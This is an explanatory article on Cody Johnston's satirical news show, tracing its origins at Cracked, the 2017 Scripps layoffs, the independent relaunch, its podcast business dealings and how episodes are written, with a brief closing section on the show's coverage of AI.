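# Cody Johnston: from Some News at Cracked to Some More News

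## Johnston at Cracked, Some News and the 2017 layoffs

Cody Johnston is an American comedy writer and performer who hosts Some More News, a satirical YouTube series about politics and the media. The series began in May 2017 as Some News, a short segment from the humor website Cracked.com. That December, Cracked laid off most of its staff, including Johnston, who had worked there for about seven years. In early 2018, he and the producer Katy Stoll brought the show back as an independent production.

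Cracked started in 1958 as a humor magazine that openly copied the layout and style of its rival, Mad. Jack O'Brien founded the website in 2005, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, and the magazine closed soon afterwards. Demand Media, the owner of advice sites such as eHow, bought Cracked in 2007. The website mainly ran comic lists, articles of 2,000 to 3,000 words that mixed odd facts with jokes. Cracked reported a few hundred thousand monthly users in 2007. In 2012 it reported 17 million monthly visitors, according to *Dying Laughing* (2018), a feature in The Ringer on the decline of online comedy companies. *Dying Laughing* also credits Cracked with helping to lift Demand Media to a valuation of $1.5 billion.

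Cracked's videos grew out of its list articles. Agents of Cracked, a web series from 2009, drew 20 million views over three seasons. After Hours followed in July 2010, and Know Your Meme describes it as a video debate built on the site's articles. Tubefilter (2012), a trade publication for online video, described the show as its second season began. Four Cracked regulars (Daniel O'Brien, Katie Willert, Michael Swaim and Soren Bowie) sit in a Los Angeles café and argue about films, games and comics, while clips, photographs and short animations illustrate their arguments. The season opened with a debate about whether Mario, the video-game plumber, is a terrible person. By 2012 Cracked had ten web series of its own, and video made up about 30 percent of what it published.

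### Johnston's work at Cracked

Johnston joined Cracked around 2010, according to a longer version of Wikipedia's *Cody Johnston* that editors have since shortened. That version cites no source for the date, and no known statement from Cracked or Johnston confirms it. It also lists a 2008 creative writing degree from Ohio State University, which editors had marked as needing a citation and which is also unconfirmed.

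Wikipedia lists Johnston's work at Cracked as writing, video production, editing, animation and visual effects. Earwolf's *Cody Johnston*, a profile on the podcast network that carried the Cracked Podcast, has much the same list and adds columnist, performer and, as a joke, "professional scientist". By August 2017 Johnston was Cracked's head of video, according to the description of a podcast episode about the film Inception. The description does not explain what the post involved, but if the title had its usual meaning, Johnston was in charge of the part of Cracked that its owner was about to cut.

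Johnston played recurring supporting parts in After Hours and co-starred with Swaim and Stoll in another Cracked series, The Start-Up. After Hours ran until 20 November 2017, two weeks before the layoffs. Johnston and Stoll continued to work together after both series ended.

Johnston's guest appearances on the Cracked Podcast give a rough idea of how the subject matter changed. In August 2015 the topic was movie clichés. In March 2016 Johnston sat on "Team Dog" in a live debate about the best pet. A December 2016 episode looked back at the year of Donald Trump's election, but also covered two-headed sharks and the kidnapping of Kim Kardashian. For the episode of 2 October 2017, Earwolf described Johnston and the humorist Sean "Seanbaby" Reiley as Cracked's "POTUS-trackers". They went through the president's false statements with the host, Alex Schmidt, and used psychological studies to discuss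 how constant lying by a head of state affects the people who hear it. On 27 November Johnston joined a live show about stories that news outlets had neglected because they spent so much time on Trump.

This is thin evidence about Johnston's own interests, since a podcast's hosts choose its topics and many comedians were talking about Trump in 2017. Cracked had also been moving toward politics for years. Know Your Meme records complaints from 2014 about the amount of political material under the executive editor, Jason Pargin, who wrote as David Wong. Politics also brought in readers. In *Scripps Scripts Multilayered Digital Story*, a late 2016 profile of Cracked's new owner in the trade magazine Broadcasting & Cable, the executive Adam Symson reported record traffic in the days before and after the election. His chief executive, Rich Boehne, called Cracked's satire "no different from The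 Daily Show", the television news parody. A weekly news comedy was a natural next step for Cracked.

### Some News

Some News started in May 2017 on Cracked's YouTube channel. Wikipedia describes it as a short topical segment in which Johnston delivered the week's headlines in a satirical and increasingly exasperated tone. Most of the comedy came from his host's inability to stay as calm as a newsreader is supposed to be.

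TheTVDB, an online database of television and web series, lists 26 episodes between May and December 2017. If the last one appeared by the day of the layoffs, the show averaged a little less than one episode a week over about thirty weeks. The database credits Adam Ganser, who had also directed episodes of After Hours, on 26 installments between 7 May and 14 October, and Daniel O'Brien on one, without specifying their roles. Ganser's 26 credits match the season's episode count but end two months before the season does, so they may include some of the specials that TheTVDB lists separately from June 2017 onward.

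No critic is known to have described any of the 2017 episodes in detail, so it is hard to tell how closely the early segment resembled the later long video essays. The closest thing to a contemporary account of Johnston's method is the October podcast, which came with footnotes and whose jokes drew on a list of specific false claims and on published research. Cracked's lists had worked in a similar way for a decade. Some News probably kept some of that approach, but the surviving descriptions mention only headlines and tone.

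### The Scripps purchase and the layoffs

E.W. Scripps, a Cincinnati broadcaster with 33 television stations, owned Cracked during this period. *Scripps acquires leading digital-media humor brand Cracked to expand millennial reach* (Micheli, 2016) announced the purchase on 12 April 2016. Scripps paid Demand Media $39 million in cash, roughly three and a half times Cracked's 2015 revenue of about $11 million. Cracked made a profit that year and earned its money from advertising. Its selling points were a young, mostly male audience and unusually loyal readers. Half of its readers came straight to the site instead of through a search engine or a social network, and users spent an average of eight minutes with its articles and videos.

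Scripps wanted to bring that audience to video, especially "over-the-top" video, which reaches televisions through the internet without a cable subscription. Cracked already had a production arm, Cracked Studios. Gutelle's *E.W. Scripps Company To Acquire Cracked For $39 Million* reported that Symson also saw a market for comedy about current events, and that he told Variety humor was "the lens through which millennials see the news". Some News fits that description well, though nothing suggests that Scripps asked for it.

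On 3 November 2017, almost nineteen months after buying Cracked, Scripps announced a $35.7 million impairment charge on it in *Scripps reports third-quarter 2017 results* (Micheli, 2017). A company takes an impairment charge when it concludes that something it bought is worth less than the value in its books, and lowers that value. No cash changes hands. In its quarterly filing, Scripps attributed about $29 million of the charge to goodwill, which is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets, and $6.3 million to intangible assets. The charge equaled more than 90 percent of what Scripps had paid for Cracked. Scripps gave two reasons for it in the filing, the "slower development of our original revenue model" and a new plan that would make Cracked a smaller business.

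Symson, by then chief executive of Scripps, promised investors that he would cut Cracked's expenses, reduce investment in it and make it profitable in 2018, which meant that people would lose their jobs. Scripps had already eliminated four jobs at Cracked that quarter, according to *Scripps CEO plans 'comprehensive look' at corporate costs*, a report by WCPO, a Cincinnati television station that Scripps owns.

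On Monday, 4 December, Johnston, Stoll, the writer Tom Reimann and several colleagues announced on Twitter that they no longer worked for Cracked and were looking for work. TheTVDB lists Reimann in the credits for Some More News a year later. That evening, Pargin replied to a reader who had asked on the site's forum whether something had happened to Cracked, saying that a core group of editors remained but that several of the Los Angeles staff had gone.

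Splinter's *Cracked Lays Off 25 As the Great Digital Media Purge Continues* (2017) reported that Cracked had laid off 25 people, a figure provided by Scripps spokeswoman Kari Wethington. They were a majority of the staff. Wikipedia describes the layoffs as a cut to the video department, which is consistent with Wethington's statement that Cracked would go back to producing more written work.

### Why two million subscribers were not enough

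Cracked had about two million YouTube subscribers by the time of the layoffs. Subscribing to a YouTube channel is free, so Cracked relied on advertisers to pay for its videos. Splinter reported that the growth in subscribers had not brought the increase in cash flow that Scripps expected.

On the day of the write-off, Symson explained what had gone wrong when a Wells Fargo analyst asked about it in Scripps' *SSP Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017). Publishers sell advertising mainly through direct sales, in which their own staff negotiate the price of a campaign with a company, and programmatic sales, in which software auctions off each advertising slot automatically, usually for much less. Symson said that the brand still appealed to younger audiences and that programmatic advertising did bring in money, but that direct sales had been "very soft". Scripps had been spending because it expected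 direct sales to grow, and it stopped when they did not.

Symson also mentioned that national advertising had been weak across the industry that summer, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The same slowdown affected Scripps' podcast company, Midroll, and its video news service, Newsy, yet Scripps expected their combined revenue to grow by about 60 percent in 2017 and kept investing in both.

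Video made the shortfall more expensive. Many publishers had made the same bet since about the spring of 2016, in what became known as the "pivot to video". *The secret cost of pivoting to video* (2017), in the Columbia Journalism Review, presented the strategy as a mock recipe in which a publisher lays off its writers, who produce stories quickly and cheaply for its own site, makes video instead, and waits for profits to appear somehow. The article argued that video costs far more than text and finds its audience only on platforms owned by other companies, such as Facebook and YouTube.

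Those platforms kept much of the money. Matt Klinman, a comedy writer who had worked for Funny or Die, told The Ringer that the technology companies were taking all of it and leaving nothing for the people who did the work. That was an exaggeration in YouTube's case, since it passed on a small share of its advertising revenue. On Facebook, most publishers could not earn anything directly from the videos they posted, and the few who could made pennies per thousand showings. The YouTube audience for Some News was therefore worth less to Cracked than its size might suggest. The loyal readers that Scripps had paid for in 2016 came to Cracked's own pages, where Cracked controlled the advertising.

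The Ringer's description of what happened at Cracked as a "failed pivot to video" slightly oversimplifies it. Cracked had been making web series, some of them popular, since 2009, long before pivoting to video became fashionable. After 2016, the owner changed, as did how much the owner expected video to earn. The order of events also differs from the one the Columbia Journalism Review described, because Cracked ended by cutting its video makers and returning to text.

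It is unclear how much of the loss came from video. Scripps did not publish separate revenue figures for Cracked in 2017, and the $5.7 million its digital division lost in the third quarter also covers Midroll, Newsy and the websites of its local stations. The write-off is also a poor measure of the video team's results, because a goodwill charge partly reflects how much the buyer paid. Symson had championed the purchase as chief digital officer and had an obvious interest in blaming a soft market. Some News was seven months old when the layoffs came, and neither its viewing figures nor its costs are public. It may have been losing money, or it may just have been in a department that was being cut.

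Johnston and Stoll were looking for work just as the companies most likely to hire them were also shrinking. In the same week as the layoffs at Cracked, news came out that the technology site Mashable had been sold for less than $50 million, under a fifth of its valuation when it announced its own turn to video in early 2016. About 50 people lost their jobs there. Funny or Die, which had cut 30 percent of its staff in 2016, laid off more people in January 2018.

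Cracked had recently begun selling memberships to raise money directly from its audience. On the day of the layoffs, Pargin told members on an internal forum that they could have a refund, since some of the people they had signed up to support were gone. A few months later, Johnston and Stoll were asking viewers to pay for the show through the subscription website Patreon.

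## Some More News and Even More News as an independent business

Patreon, which keeps a percentage of each subscription, suited Johnston and Stoll in early 2018. Cracked kept its YouTube channel and its two million subscribers, so the two men had to build a new channel, which would earn very little from advertising at first. A few thousand people paying a few dollars each could support a small show much sooner than advertisers would.

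TheTVDB lists the first independent episodes in March 2018, about three months after the layoffs, and 23 by the end of December. That is roughly one every two weeks, compared with nearly one a week for Some News in 2017. Johnston and Stoll no longer had the support of Cracked's video department. Episodes may also have been getting longer, since the show gradually changed from a run through the headlines into long video essays. In 2019 the count rose to 39.

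Johnston hosted, and Stoll produced and performed. PodcastOne (2023), the network that now sells the podcasts' advertising, credited Johnston as the creator of Some More News and described Stoll as an actress and producer who frequently co-hosted it. Their early plans are less clear. According to the longer version of Wikipedia's article on Johnston, they discussed the future of the series with Paste, a culture magazine, in May 2018, but the article gives no details of the discussion.

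In October 2019 the Streamy Awards, which honor online video, nominated Some More News in the news category, although Johnston and Stoll had both come from comedy. The show was then about a year and a half old and does not appear to have won. TheTVDB's description mixes news and comedy, calling the series an "independent news show hosted by news dude Cody Johnston".

### Even More News

The sister podcast, Even More News, began in the same spring as the relaunch. Its fifth episode came out on 25 April 2018, so if it was weekly from the start, the first appeared in late March. The fifth episode's notes (Even More News, 2018) list Fox News host Sean Hannity's real estate, the founder of the Coachella music festival, possible comebacks for Louis C.K. and Matt Lauer, and the right's new enthusiasm for Kanye West. The hosts also discussed offensive tweets about the deaths of powerful people, and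 the notes include a joke in capital letters that they agreed completely on the subject.

A conversation between two people takes much less work than a scripted video with clips and graphics, so in 2018 the podcast could come out every week, while the main show came out about every two weeks. The podcast could also follow the news more closely, though an episode could still be out of date by the time it was released. In the Even More News notes for 28 June 2018, which mention some "very unsettling" Supreme Court cases, the hosts explained that they had recorded the episode before Justice Anthony Kennedy's retirement became public.

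Most of the early subjects were political. In June 2018 Johnston and Stoll discussed the separation of migrant children from their parents, President Trump's behavior at the G7 summit, the meeting with North Korea, and the National Football League's policy on the national anthem. In September they discussed Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court in three of the month's four episodes. According to the Even More News notes for 5 September, the hosts would also answer a question from Patreon that "isn't specifically about the news, huzzah", so paying supporters had at least a small part in the podcast by then.

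The podcast, a free weekly chat, also advertised the video series, which was more expensive to make. Its notes regularly included a request to support Some More News, with a link to Patreon. Until at least late June 2018 that link led to a page under Johnston's name, and by 12 September it led to one under the name of the show.

By 2023, Even More News came out on Fridays, two days after the main show. In 2026, Jonathan Harris often joins the two hosts, and some weeks have two episodes.

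### Worst Year Ever

On 29 September 2019, before the 2020 presidential election, Johnston and Stoll used the Even More News (2019) feed to announce a third show, Worst Year Ever. They hosted the podcast with the journalist Robert Evans, who already hosted Behind the Bastards and It Could Happen Here. The A.V. Club's *For Inauguration Week, here are the best podcasts about the worst administration* calls Evans an "ex-Cracked editor", so all three hosts had worked for Cracked.

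The plan was to cover the election by traveling around the country, from the Iowa caucuses to gun shows and anti-vaccine conventions. The COVID-19 pandemic became one of the podcast's main subjects instead, and presumably ended much of the travel. The show continued after 2020. The catalog entry for Cool Zone Media and iHeartPodcasts' *Worst Year Ever* (2022) lists 156 episodes, slightly more than one a week, with the latest from 5 May 2022. In another directory's entry for *Worst Year Ever*, the first episode listed is described as "not the last episode", though it may well have been.

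The extra work may have slowed the main show. TheTVDB lists 39 episodes of Some More News in 2019, 33 in 2020, 32 in 2021, and 44 in 2022, the year Worst Year Ever stopped. The pandemic could also explain the dip, since it made filming harder. From 2022 to 2025 the show released 40 to 44 episodes a year, and it released 16 from January to May 2026.

### Where the money comes from

The show still earns money from Patreon, as well as from similar memberships sold through YouTube and from merchandise. The rest comes from its share of YouTube's advertising revenue and from sponsors whose products it promotes during episodes. A podcast network finds sponsors for the audio versions.

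Johnston and Stoll do not publish accounts, so it is impossible to say which of these matters most, but they carry different risks. Patreon subscribers pay in small amounts, and a show loses them one at a time. Money from a network arrives in larger sums, but only after the network has sold the advertising, collected from the advertisers and taken its share. The podcaster has usually released the episode long before then, and depends on the network to pass the money on. This dependence became a serious problem in 2023 for podcasters at Kast Media, the company that then represented Some More News.

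### Kast Media's collapse

Kast produced podcasts and sold advertising for them. In the spring of 2023 it agreed to transfer a group of its shows to LiveOne, a music and entertainment company that had owned PodcastOne since 2020. Passionfruit's *Kast Media’s Crumbling Means Smaller Channels Take Heaviest Hits* put the number of shows at more than 25. LiveOne was to pay in its own stock and warned in May that the deal might not go through.

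About two months after the companies announced their plan, the wrestling podcasters Jim Cornette and Brian Last spent almost an hour of their show on Kast. Podnews' *Kast Media accused of "not paying creators"* reported their allegation that Kast had not paid them for some time for the advertising it sold on their program. They had been told that if they signed an agreement and LiveOne completed the purchase, they would get two-thirds of the money owed in cash and the rest in shares. They said Kast's own lawyer had warned that Kast would probably go bankrupt if the purchase fell through.

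The comedian Theo Von turned down a similar offer and complained about it in a video that spread widely just as PodcastOne was listing its shares on the stock market. Von suspected that the company wanted the podcasts to raise its share price and would then pay the podcasters out of the gain. In an interview quoted in *PodcastOne IPO collides with viral takedown video from comedian Theo Von* (2023), LiveOne's chief executive, Robert Ellin, said instead that he hoped to help the creators Kast had hurt. He called Kast "a very distressed, troubled asset" that owed its podcasters a lot of money and could not pay them. PodcastOne dropped a plan to hire Kast's founder, Colin Thomson.

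Kast later filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it works out how much of its debt it can repay. Its court papers listed nearly $700,000 in assets and more than $6.3 million in liabilities, including $456,398 owed to Von, according to Net Influencer's *Financial Fallout*. On 3 June 2025, Kast Media (2025) announced that the court had confirmed its restructuring plan, which about 85 percent of the creditors who voted had supported.

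Cornette and the company behind the wrestling podcasts also sued. Slam Wrestling, a wrestling news site, reported their claim that Thomson had withheld payments while continuing to collect and "factor" the advertising revenue from their shows. Factoring means selling unpaid invoices to a finance company at a discount to get cash sooner. If the claim is true, Kast collected the podcasters' future income early and kept it. The complaint cites $6.9 million in unpaid obligations to podcasters and $11.3 million in total liabilities. The latter is well above the total in the bankruptcy papers, though the two totals may refer to different dates. The complaint also names PodcastOne, which now sells advertising for Some More News as Kast once did, and LiveOne as defendants, accusing them of fraudulent business practices.

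It is unclear whether Kast owed Johnston and Stoll money. Passionfruit described a plan for PodcastOne to manage advertising for shows that Kast had not paid, and Some More News moved to PodcastOne as part of the same deal, so Kast quite possibly owed them something. But no report on the affair names the show among the unpaid, and Johnston and Stoll are not known to have complained publicly. The trouble did not visibly interrupt their work. TheTVDB lists 40 episodes for 2023 and 41 for 2024, only slightly fewer than in 2022. If Kast did miss some advertising payments, income from paying subscribers could have kept the show going.

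### The move to PodcastOne

On 12 July 2023, while the purchase from Kast was still only proposed, PodcastOne announced it had obtained "exclusive network distribution and advertising sales rights" to the podcasts Some More News and Even More News. The announcement does not make clear whether the rights also cover sponsorships in the YouTube version. PodcastOne's president, Kit Gray, gave the coming election year as a reason to want the shows and talked of growing their "advertiser audience".

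PodcastOne renewed the agreement in 2024 or later. Its announcement is undated but mentions another podcast that joined the network in 2024. It describes a "multiyear extension" for The Prosecutors, a true-crime show, but doesn't state the length of the Some More News renewal. PodcastOne's chief content officer, Eli Dvorkin, said the network had increased the audience and revenue of every show it was renewing. Dvorkin gave no numbers, and a company that sells advertising has good reason to describe its shows as growing.

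### How large the audience is

The most detailed audience figures also come from PodcastOne, in the July 2023 announcement:

| Measure | PodcastOne's figure, July 2023 |
|---|---|
| YouTube subscribers | over 750,000 |
| Hosts' combined social media following | over 350,000 |
| Episodes produced | over 425 |
| "All-time consumption" | over 115 million |

The subscriber count is the easiest figure to interpret because YouTube displays it publicly. When Cracked laid off Johnston and Stoll, it had two million subscribers, which it had needed a slate of series to reach. In a little over five years, Johnston and Stoll had attracted more than a third as many.

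The episode count must combine the two shows. TheTVDB lists 171 independent episodes of Some More News from 2018 through 2022 and 40 in 2023, which would make about 190 by that July. A weekly podcast running since spring 2018 could easily account for the rest.

"All-time consumption" is vaguer. PodcastOne did not define it, but it presumably adds video views to audio downloads. The total averages about 270,000 per episode across 425 episodes. That average obscures the difference between popular videos, which can collect views for years, and podcasts about the week's news, which most people listen to within days. It also doesn't measure how many different people were watching, because someone who follows both shows counts again with every episode.

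PodcastOne did not update these figures when it renewed the agreement. The directory entry for PodcastOne's *Some More News* is more recent but much weaker evidence. It gives the audio version an average of 4.8 out of 5 from 7,023 ratings on four podcast services. People who rate a podcast tend to like it, so the ratings indicate several thousand committed listeners but not the size of the wider audience.

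### What "independent" means here

Some More News is independent in the sense that no media company is known to own it. PodcastOne announced that it had acquired rights to distribute the podcasts and sell their advertising, which is different from buying the shows. The contract is not public, nor are any terms Johnston and Stoll may have agreed with Cracked when they revived the format under a new name.

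The directory entry with the ratings also has a copyright notice that names PodcastOne. This seems to count against the show's independence, but the notice is almost certainly a standard line that the network attaches to its podcasts, because it runs from 2002 to 2025 and Some More News did not exist until 2018. The copyright notice for Worst Year Ever names iHeartMedia and could be just as automatic, but Cool Zone Media and iHeartPodcasts are also credited as that show's makers, whereas Apple's directory credits the audio version of Some More News jointly to "SomeMoreNews" and PodcastOne.

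Listeners can still notice the network's presence. In Apple's directory, the feed for PodcastOne's *Some More News* has included a bonus episode promoting *The Viall Files*, with an interview about the reality series *Love Island*. Johnston and Stoll seem unlikely to have chosen this for an audience that comes for long essays on politics. It looks like part of an advertising or promotional deal, though it is unclear who made the deal.

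The show is still exposed to the advertising market that failed Cracked. It depends on another company to sell its podcast advertising, and Kast's collapse showed how badly that can go. When Scripps lost confidence in Cracked's advertising revenue, it could dismiss the people who made Some News because it employed them. If PodcastOne lost confidence in Some More News, by contrast, it could decline to renew the agreement, and Johnston and Stoll would have to find another network or rely more heavily on their subscribers.

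## How a Some More News episode is made

Some More News, which subscribers and sponsors pay for, is mainly Johnston talking to a camera. He sits at a desk like a newsreader and delivers a long scripted argument, broken up by clips, graphics and jokes. The newsreader he plays is visibly tired. When mc, a user of the Straight Dope message board, couldn't remember the show's name and described one man with his tie askew, another user named it.

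Johnston's exhaustion is at least partly an act. The main show shares an audio feed with the more casual Even More News, and a listener who reviewed PodcastOne's feed on Audible enjoyed it "once I adjusted to Cody sounding relaxed".

The scripts also include some nonsense. An April 2024 episode about conspiracy theories gave two chapters to a recurring character called Warmbo. In PodcastOne's chapter list, "Warmbo is mad at Mimigrants" comes between 13 minutes on the theory that Taylor Swift is a government plant and ten minutes on the claim that immigrants exist only to vote for Joe Biden. The title of the second Warmbo chapter, written without spaces, urges viewers to buy "corn cream" and ends by calling Cody a liar, apparently as a parody of an advertisement. Together, the two chapters last less than three and a half minutes.

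### From ten minutes to an hour

Episodes have become much longer since 2017, as these running times from TheTVDB and the podcast directories show:

| Release date | Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2017 | The week's news | 11 |
| 17 June 2017 | The week's news | 9 |
| 7 October 2017 | Gun control | 14 |
| 20 September 2018 | The week's news | 20 |
| 13 November 2018 | The midterm elections and other news | 30 |
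| 9 April 2025 | How countries measure economic success | 57 |
| 3 June 2026 | A 1980 television film | 67 |
| 10 June 2026 | Donald Trump's allies under legal questioning | 75 |

The last two columns changed at different speeds. TheTVDB's *Vladimir Putin's War Against America, Paul Ryan's War Against Himself & More!* (2017) describes a hurried 11-minute bulletin that covered Russian tactics, the education secretary Betsy DeVos and the death of the former Fox News chief Roger Ailes. That October, six days after the mass shooting at a Las Vegas music festival, Johnston spent a whole episode on one subject. The description in TheTVDB's *Why We Constantly Avoid Talking About Gun Control* (2017) begins with a promise not to "try to be cute". The single-subject argument therefore dates from the show's time at Cracked.

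After the relaunch, the bulletins returned and grew longer. TheTVDB's *Kavanaugh, Cohen, Manafort, and Their Pal The President Are All Just Liars* (2018) lists a 20-minute episode that also revived a segment from the old show. Two months later, the half-hour episode in TheTVDB's *America's Elections, Trump's Press Abuse, Tucker Carlson's Protest Lies, and More* (2018) still covered at least six stories, including a forest fire and the forced resignation of the attorney general. The conspiracy theory episode of April 2024 ran for more than 44 minutes and had a single theme. The 2025 figure and the last one in the table are for audio versions. Advertisements may account for a few minutes of these, but they cannot explain much of the difference.

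If the episodes in the table are typical, Some News released about five hours of material in 2017 and Some More News about forty hours in 2025. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, an hour of narration is about 9,000 words, at least three times as long as one of Cracked's list articles. Clips reduce the word count somewhat, but it is still a lot for one person to write nearly every week, and Johnston does not write it alone.

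### Who writes what Johnston says

PodcastOne credited ten people for the episode of 10 June 2026. Johnston hosted and Stoll was executive producer. Tom Reimann wrote the script, David Christopher Bell was head writer, and Marco Siler-Gonzales was the researcher. Will Gordh directed and Jonathan Harris produced. Gregg Meller edited the episode, John Conway supervised post-production and made the motion graphics and visual effects, and Clint DeNisco made other graphics.

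The writer changes, but most of the other jobs stay with the same people. Another June 2026 episode, on voting rights, had the same crew, but Siler-Gonzales both researched and wrote it. Fourteen months earlier, Helen Floersh wrote the episode on the economy, again with the same people in the other jobs.

Bell has been with the show almost since the relaunch. TheTVDB lists 25 credits for Bell, under two versions of the name, between 27 August 2018 and 30 October 2019. They include a writing credit for the half-hour episode after the midterms, which is also the first of two episodes credited to Reimann. Katie Goldin has three credits from 2019, and Gordh has one, from October of that year. Volunteers compile the database, so it may well omit other people who worked on these episodes.

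At least three people in the June 2026 credits (Johnston, Stoll and Reimann) came from Cracked. Adam Ganser, who directed episodes of Some News, is not in those credits.

Johnston has no writing credit on the 10 June or voting rights episodes. His writing credit on the economy episode is for "Additional Material", which suggests that Floersh wrote most of it. He may revise scripts without taking a credit, and as the show's creator he presumably agrees with most of what he reads out. But when Johnston says "I" at the desk, both the sentence and the argument may be Reimann's or Floersh's. Even More News is better evidence of his own opinions, because he talks with Stoll and Harris there instead of performing a script.

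A production this size also takes time, which is awkward for a show about the news. Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, and Johnston, Stoll and Harris were discussing them on Even More News by 4 April. The main show's episode about the economy came out on 9 April, but its description noted that the team "wrote and shot" it before the trouble in the markets. The episode was about why official measures of economic success often fail to match people's own experience, which was still relevant after a week of bad news. A schedule like this suits longer essays on slower subjects better than it would suit the old bulletins.

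### From a television film to the state of the country

The episode of 3 June 2026 started from an old television film rather than the news. TheTVDB's *A Brief Look At A 1980 TV Movie Starring Loni Anderson* (2026) gives the episode's length as 67 minutes. It covered a YouTube copy of The Jayne Mansfield Story, including the commercials left in the recording. Anderson played Mansfield, the 1950s film star, and Arnold Schwarzenegger played her husband, the bodybuilder Mickey Hargitay. According to its description, the episode really is about how all this "explains everything wrong with the United States in 2026".

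The choice is odd but workable. A recording with the commercials left in shows what a network thought people would watch that evening and what advertisers hoped to sell them, and a writer can compare both with the present. Schwarzenegger later became governor of California, and CBS broadcast the film in October 1980, days before Ronald Reagan, another actor turned politician, won the presidency. Either connection would be an easy way to get from an old film to national politics, though it is unclear from the description which one the script used.

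An opening like this can make a familiar complaint about the country feel new, but it proves very little. One evening of television can illustrate a change in American life. The script would need evidence from outside the film to show what caused that change, and the more entertaining the film is, the more easily viewers can overlook a gap in that evidence.

The voting rights episode, which started from the Supreme Court ruling in Louisiana v. Callais, has a more conventional subject. Its chapter titles show how the argument widens. After a two-minute introduction, "Voting! Not For Everyone!" takes up more than 13 minutes, presumably on the history of who could vote. Johnston then spends eight minutes on Chief Justice John Roberts and his opposition to the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in elections. He reaches "Gerrymandering For Trump!", about drawing electoral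 districts to favor one party, only after almost 24 minutes. Next come another chapter on gerrymandering and one predicting that redistricting will get worse.

The script starts with the ruling, goes back to its history and the motives behind it, then turns to its consequences. The claim about motives is the hardest to establish. According to the description, the ruling fulfills Roberts' "lifelong dream" of decimating the act. A judge's past writings and votes can show that he opposed a law for decades, but "dream" also implies that he reasoned backward from the result he wanted, which is much harder to document.

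The published list has two more chapters, one about the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones and one called "MAGA Doesn't Believe In Anything", which refers to Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. The last chapter begins at 1:00:12, but the episode is listed as 55 minutes long. Both titles would fit the 75-minute episode of 10 June, about what happens when Trump's allies have to answer lawyers' questions, so someone probably reused that episode's notes and left these chapters in by mistake.

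### What viewers can check

Some episodes come with a list of sources. In April 2024, the notes for three episodes, on conspiracy theories, the religious right, and whether smartphones harm teenagers, linked to lists in Google Docs. The list is especially useful for the smartphone episode because researchers disagree about the subject. The episode's description presents two possible answers, depression and alienation or an "overblown moral panic", and suggests that the truth may be a little of both. Viewers can use the list to look up the research and decide whether Johnston treated each side fairly.

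The audio notes for the economy episode and for the two June 2026 episodes with full credits have no such link, though the YouTube descriptions may. Even with a good source list, viewers can see where a claim came from but have to read the source to check whether the script represents it accurately, and they cannot see what the writers read and left out. The owner of a Google document can also change it after the episode comes out. Since an hour-long script can contain dozens of factual claims, few people are likely to check more than one or two.

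The credits do not name a separate fact-checker. Siler-Gonzales, the researcher, may check the facts, but he wrote the voting rights episode, so he would have been checking his own script unless Bell or someone else did it.

Johnston also sometimes revisits old episodes. For a re-release of "Why Is Tucker Carlson?", from March 2019, he recorded an audio commentary with updates on Carlson, then a Fox News host. The notes on PodcastOne's site link to a New Yorker article about Fox News that the episode refers to. For a re-release of the 2021 episode "Why Is Conservative Comedy So... Not Very Good?", Johnston and Bell recorded a new discussion about films from the conservative media company The Daily Wire and why conservative comedy so often reacts to the left.

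These commentaries let listeners hear Johnston, and sometimes his head writer, discuss a script outside the newsreader role. They are less useful as a check on accuracy, since both descriptions mention new developments but neither mentions corrections to the original. The re-release on comedy also advertised a follow-up due the next week, and old episodes can fill the feed when the team has no new one ready. Over the 2024–25 holidays, the hosts filled a gap with a lighter podcast called Way Less News, whose subjects included the dating show Love Is Blind, according to PodcastOne's listing.

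### "Always fair"

The show is billed in its standard description as an "always fair, always well-researched, but most importantly, always entertaining" take on the news. "Always fair" probably goes back to a joke from the Cracked years. Fox News used the slogan "Fair and Balanced" for about two decades, and news broke in mid-June 2017 that the network had dropped it. That same week, according to TheTVDB's *President Donald Trump Hates Trumpcare, CNN Is Bad News* (2017), Some News took over "the mantle of 'fair and balanced'". Johnston and his colleagues were mocking a partisan network for claiming to be neutral, and "always fair" is a similar joke.

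They have never hidden which side they are on. The September 2018 description called Trump and three associates liars who lie "because they're bad!" In the episode on the religious right, they asked whether there was room for Christianity "in leftism", which assumes an audience on the left. Ground News, one of the show's regular sponsors, helps readers compare how different outlets cover a story and "see through biased coverage", and viewers could reasonably use it to assess Some More News too.

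The show is not fair in the sense of treating both parties equally, and it does not seriously claim to be. A partisan show can still quote opponents accurately and admit when the evidence is mixed, as the smartphone episode at least set out to do. The 10 June episode is relatively easy to test because it compares what Trump's allies say on television and social media with what they say in front of lawyers. Where both records are public, a viewer can look up the full exchange and check whether the clip left out an answer that would have undermined the joke.

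## How the show came to cover technology and AI

Amazon Music's profile of Some More News lists AI as one of the show's subjects, along with Donald Trump, drag queens, the food system and greenwashing. Johnston devoted a full episode to AI in June 2023, six years after Some News began, and another to AI-generated images in January 2025. In September 2025, he covered the political power of the owners of technology companies.

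Johnston and Stoll had reason to be interested in these companies much earlier. They had lost their jobs at Cracked partly because so much advertising money went to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. A show that criticizes the news media also eventually has to cover the companies that decide which news people see. It is unclear which technology company or owner Johnston first covered at length.

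### The AI episode of June 2023

Some More News' 57-minute *What Are The Real Dangers Of A.I.?* came out on 14 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. According to its description, it covers AI hype, companies that are "desperate" to cut costs with AI, and a "theory among some rich people" that AI will destroy civilization.

The description gives no examples and names no companies. The three claims can be checked against other evidence, but the description doesn't show how well Johnston defended them or what jokes he made. The audio notes link to a list of sources but don't credit a writer, so it is unclear whose arguments they were. The sponsors in the notes sold a mattress cover, a private internet connection, cannabis products and a nutritional powder, and had no obvious stake in the subject.

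Someone can dismiss AI as hype and still worry about its effect on jobs. A company can lay off an illustrator because its managers believe the software is good enough, and they may believe that because of the hype. Publishers made this kind of mistake during the pivot to video, and Johnston had seen a version of it at Cracked.

Hollywood's screenwriters were already on strike when the episode came out, and their demands included limits on AI. Amazon Music's profile of Some More News mentions an episode in which the writer Parker Molloy discussed the screenwriters' strikes, but it doesn't mention whether AI came up. In September 2023 the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI. The strike is good evidence that writers expected studios to use AI to cut costs, but weaker evidence that the studios had already done so.

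### The charge of hype, three years later

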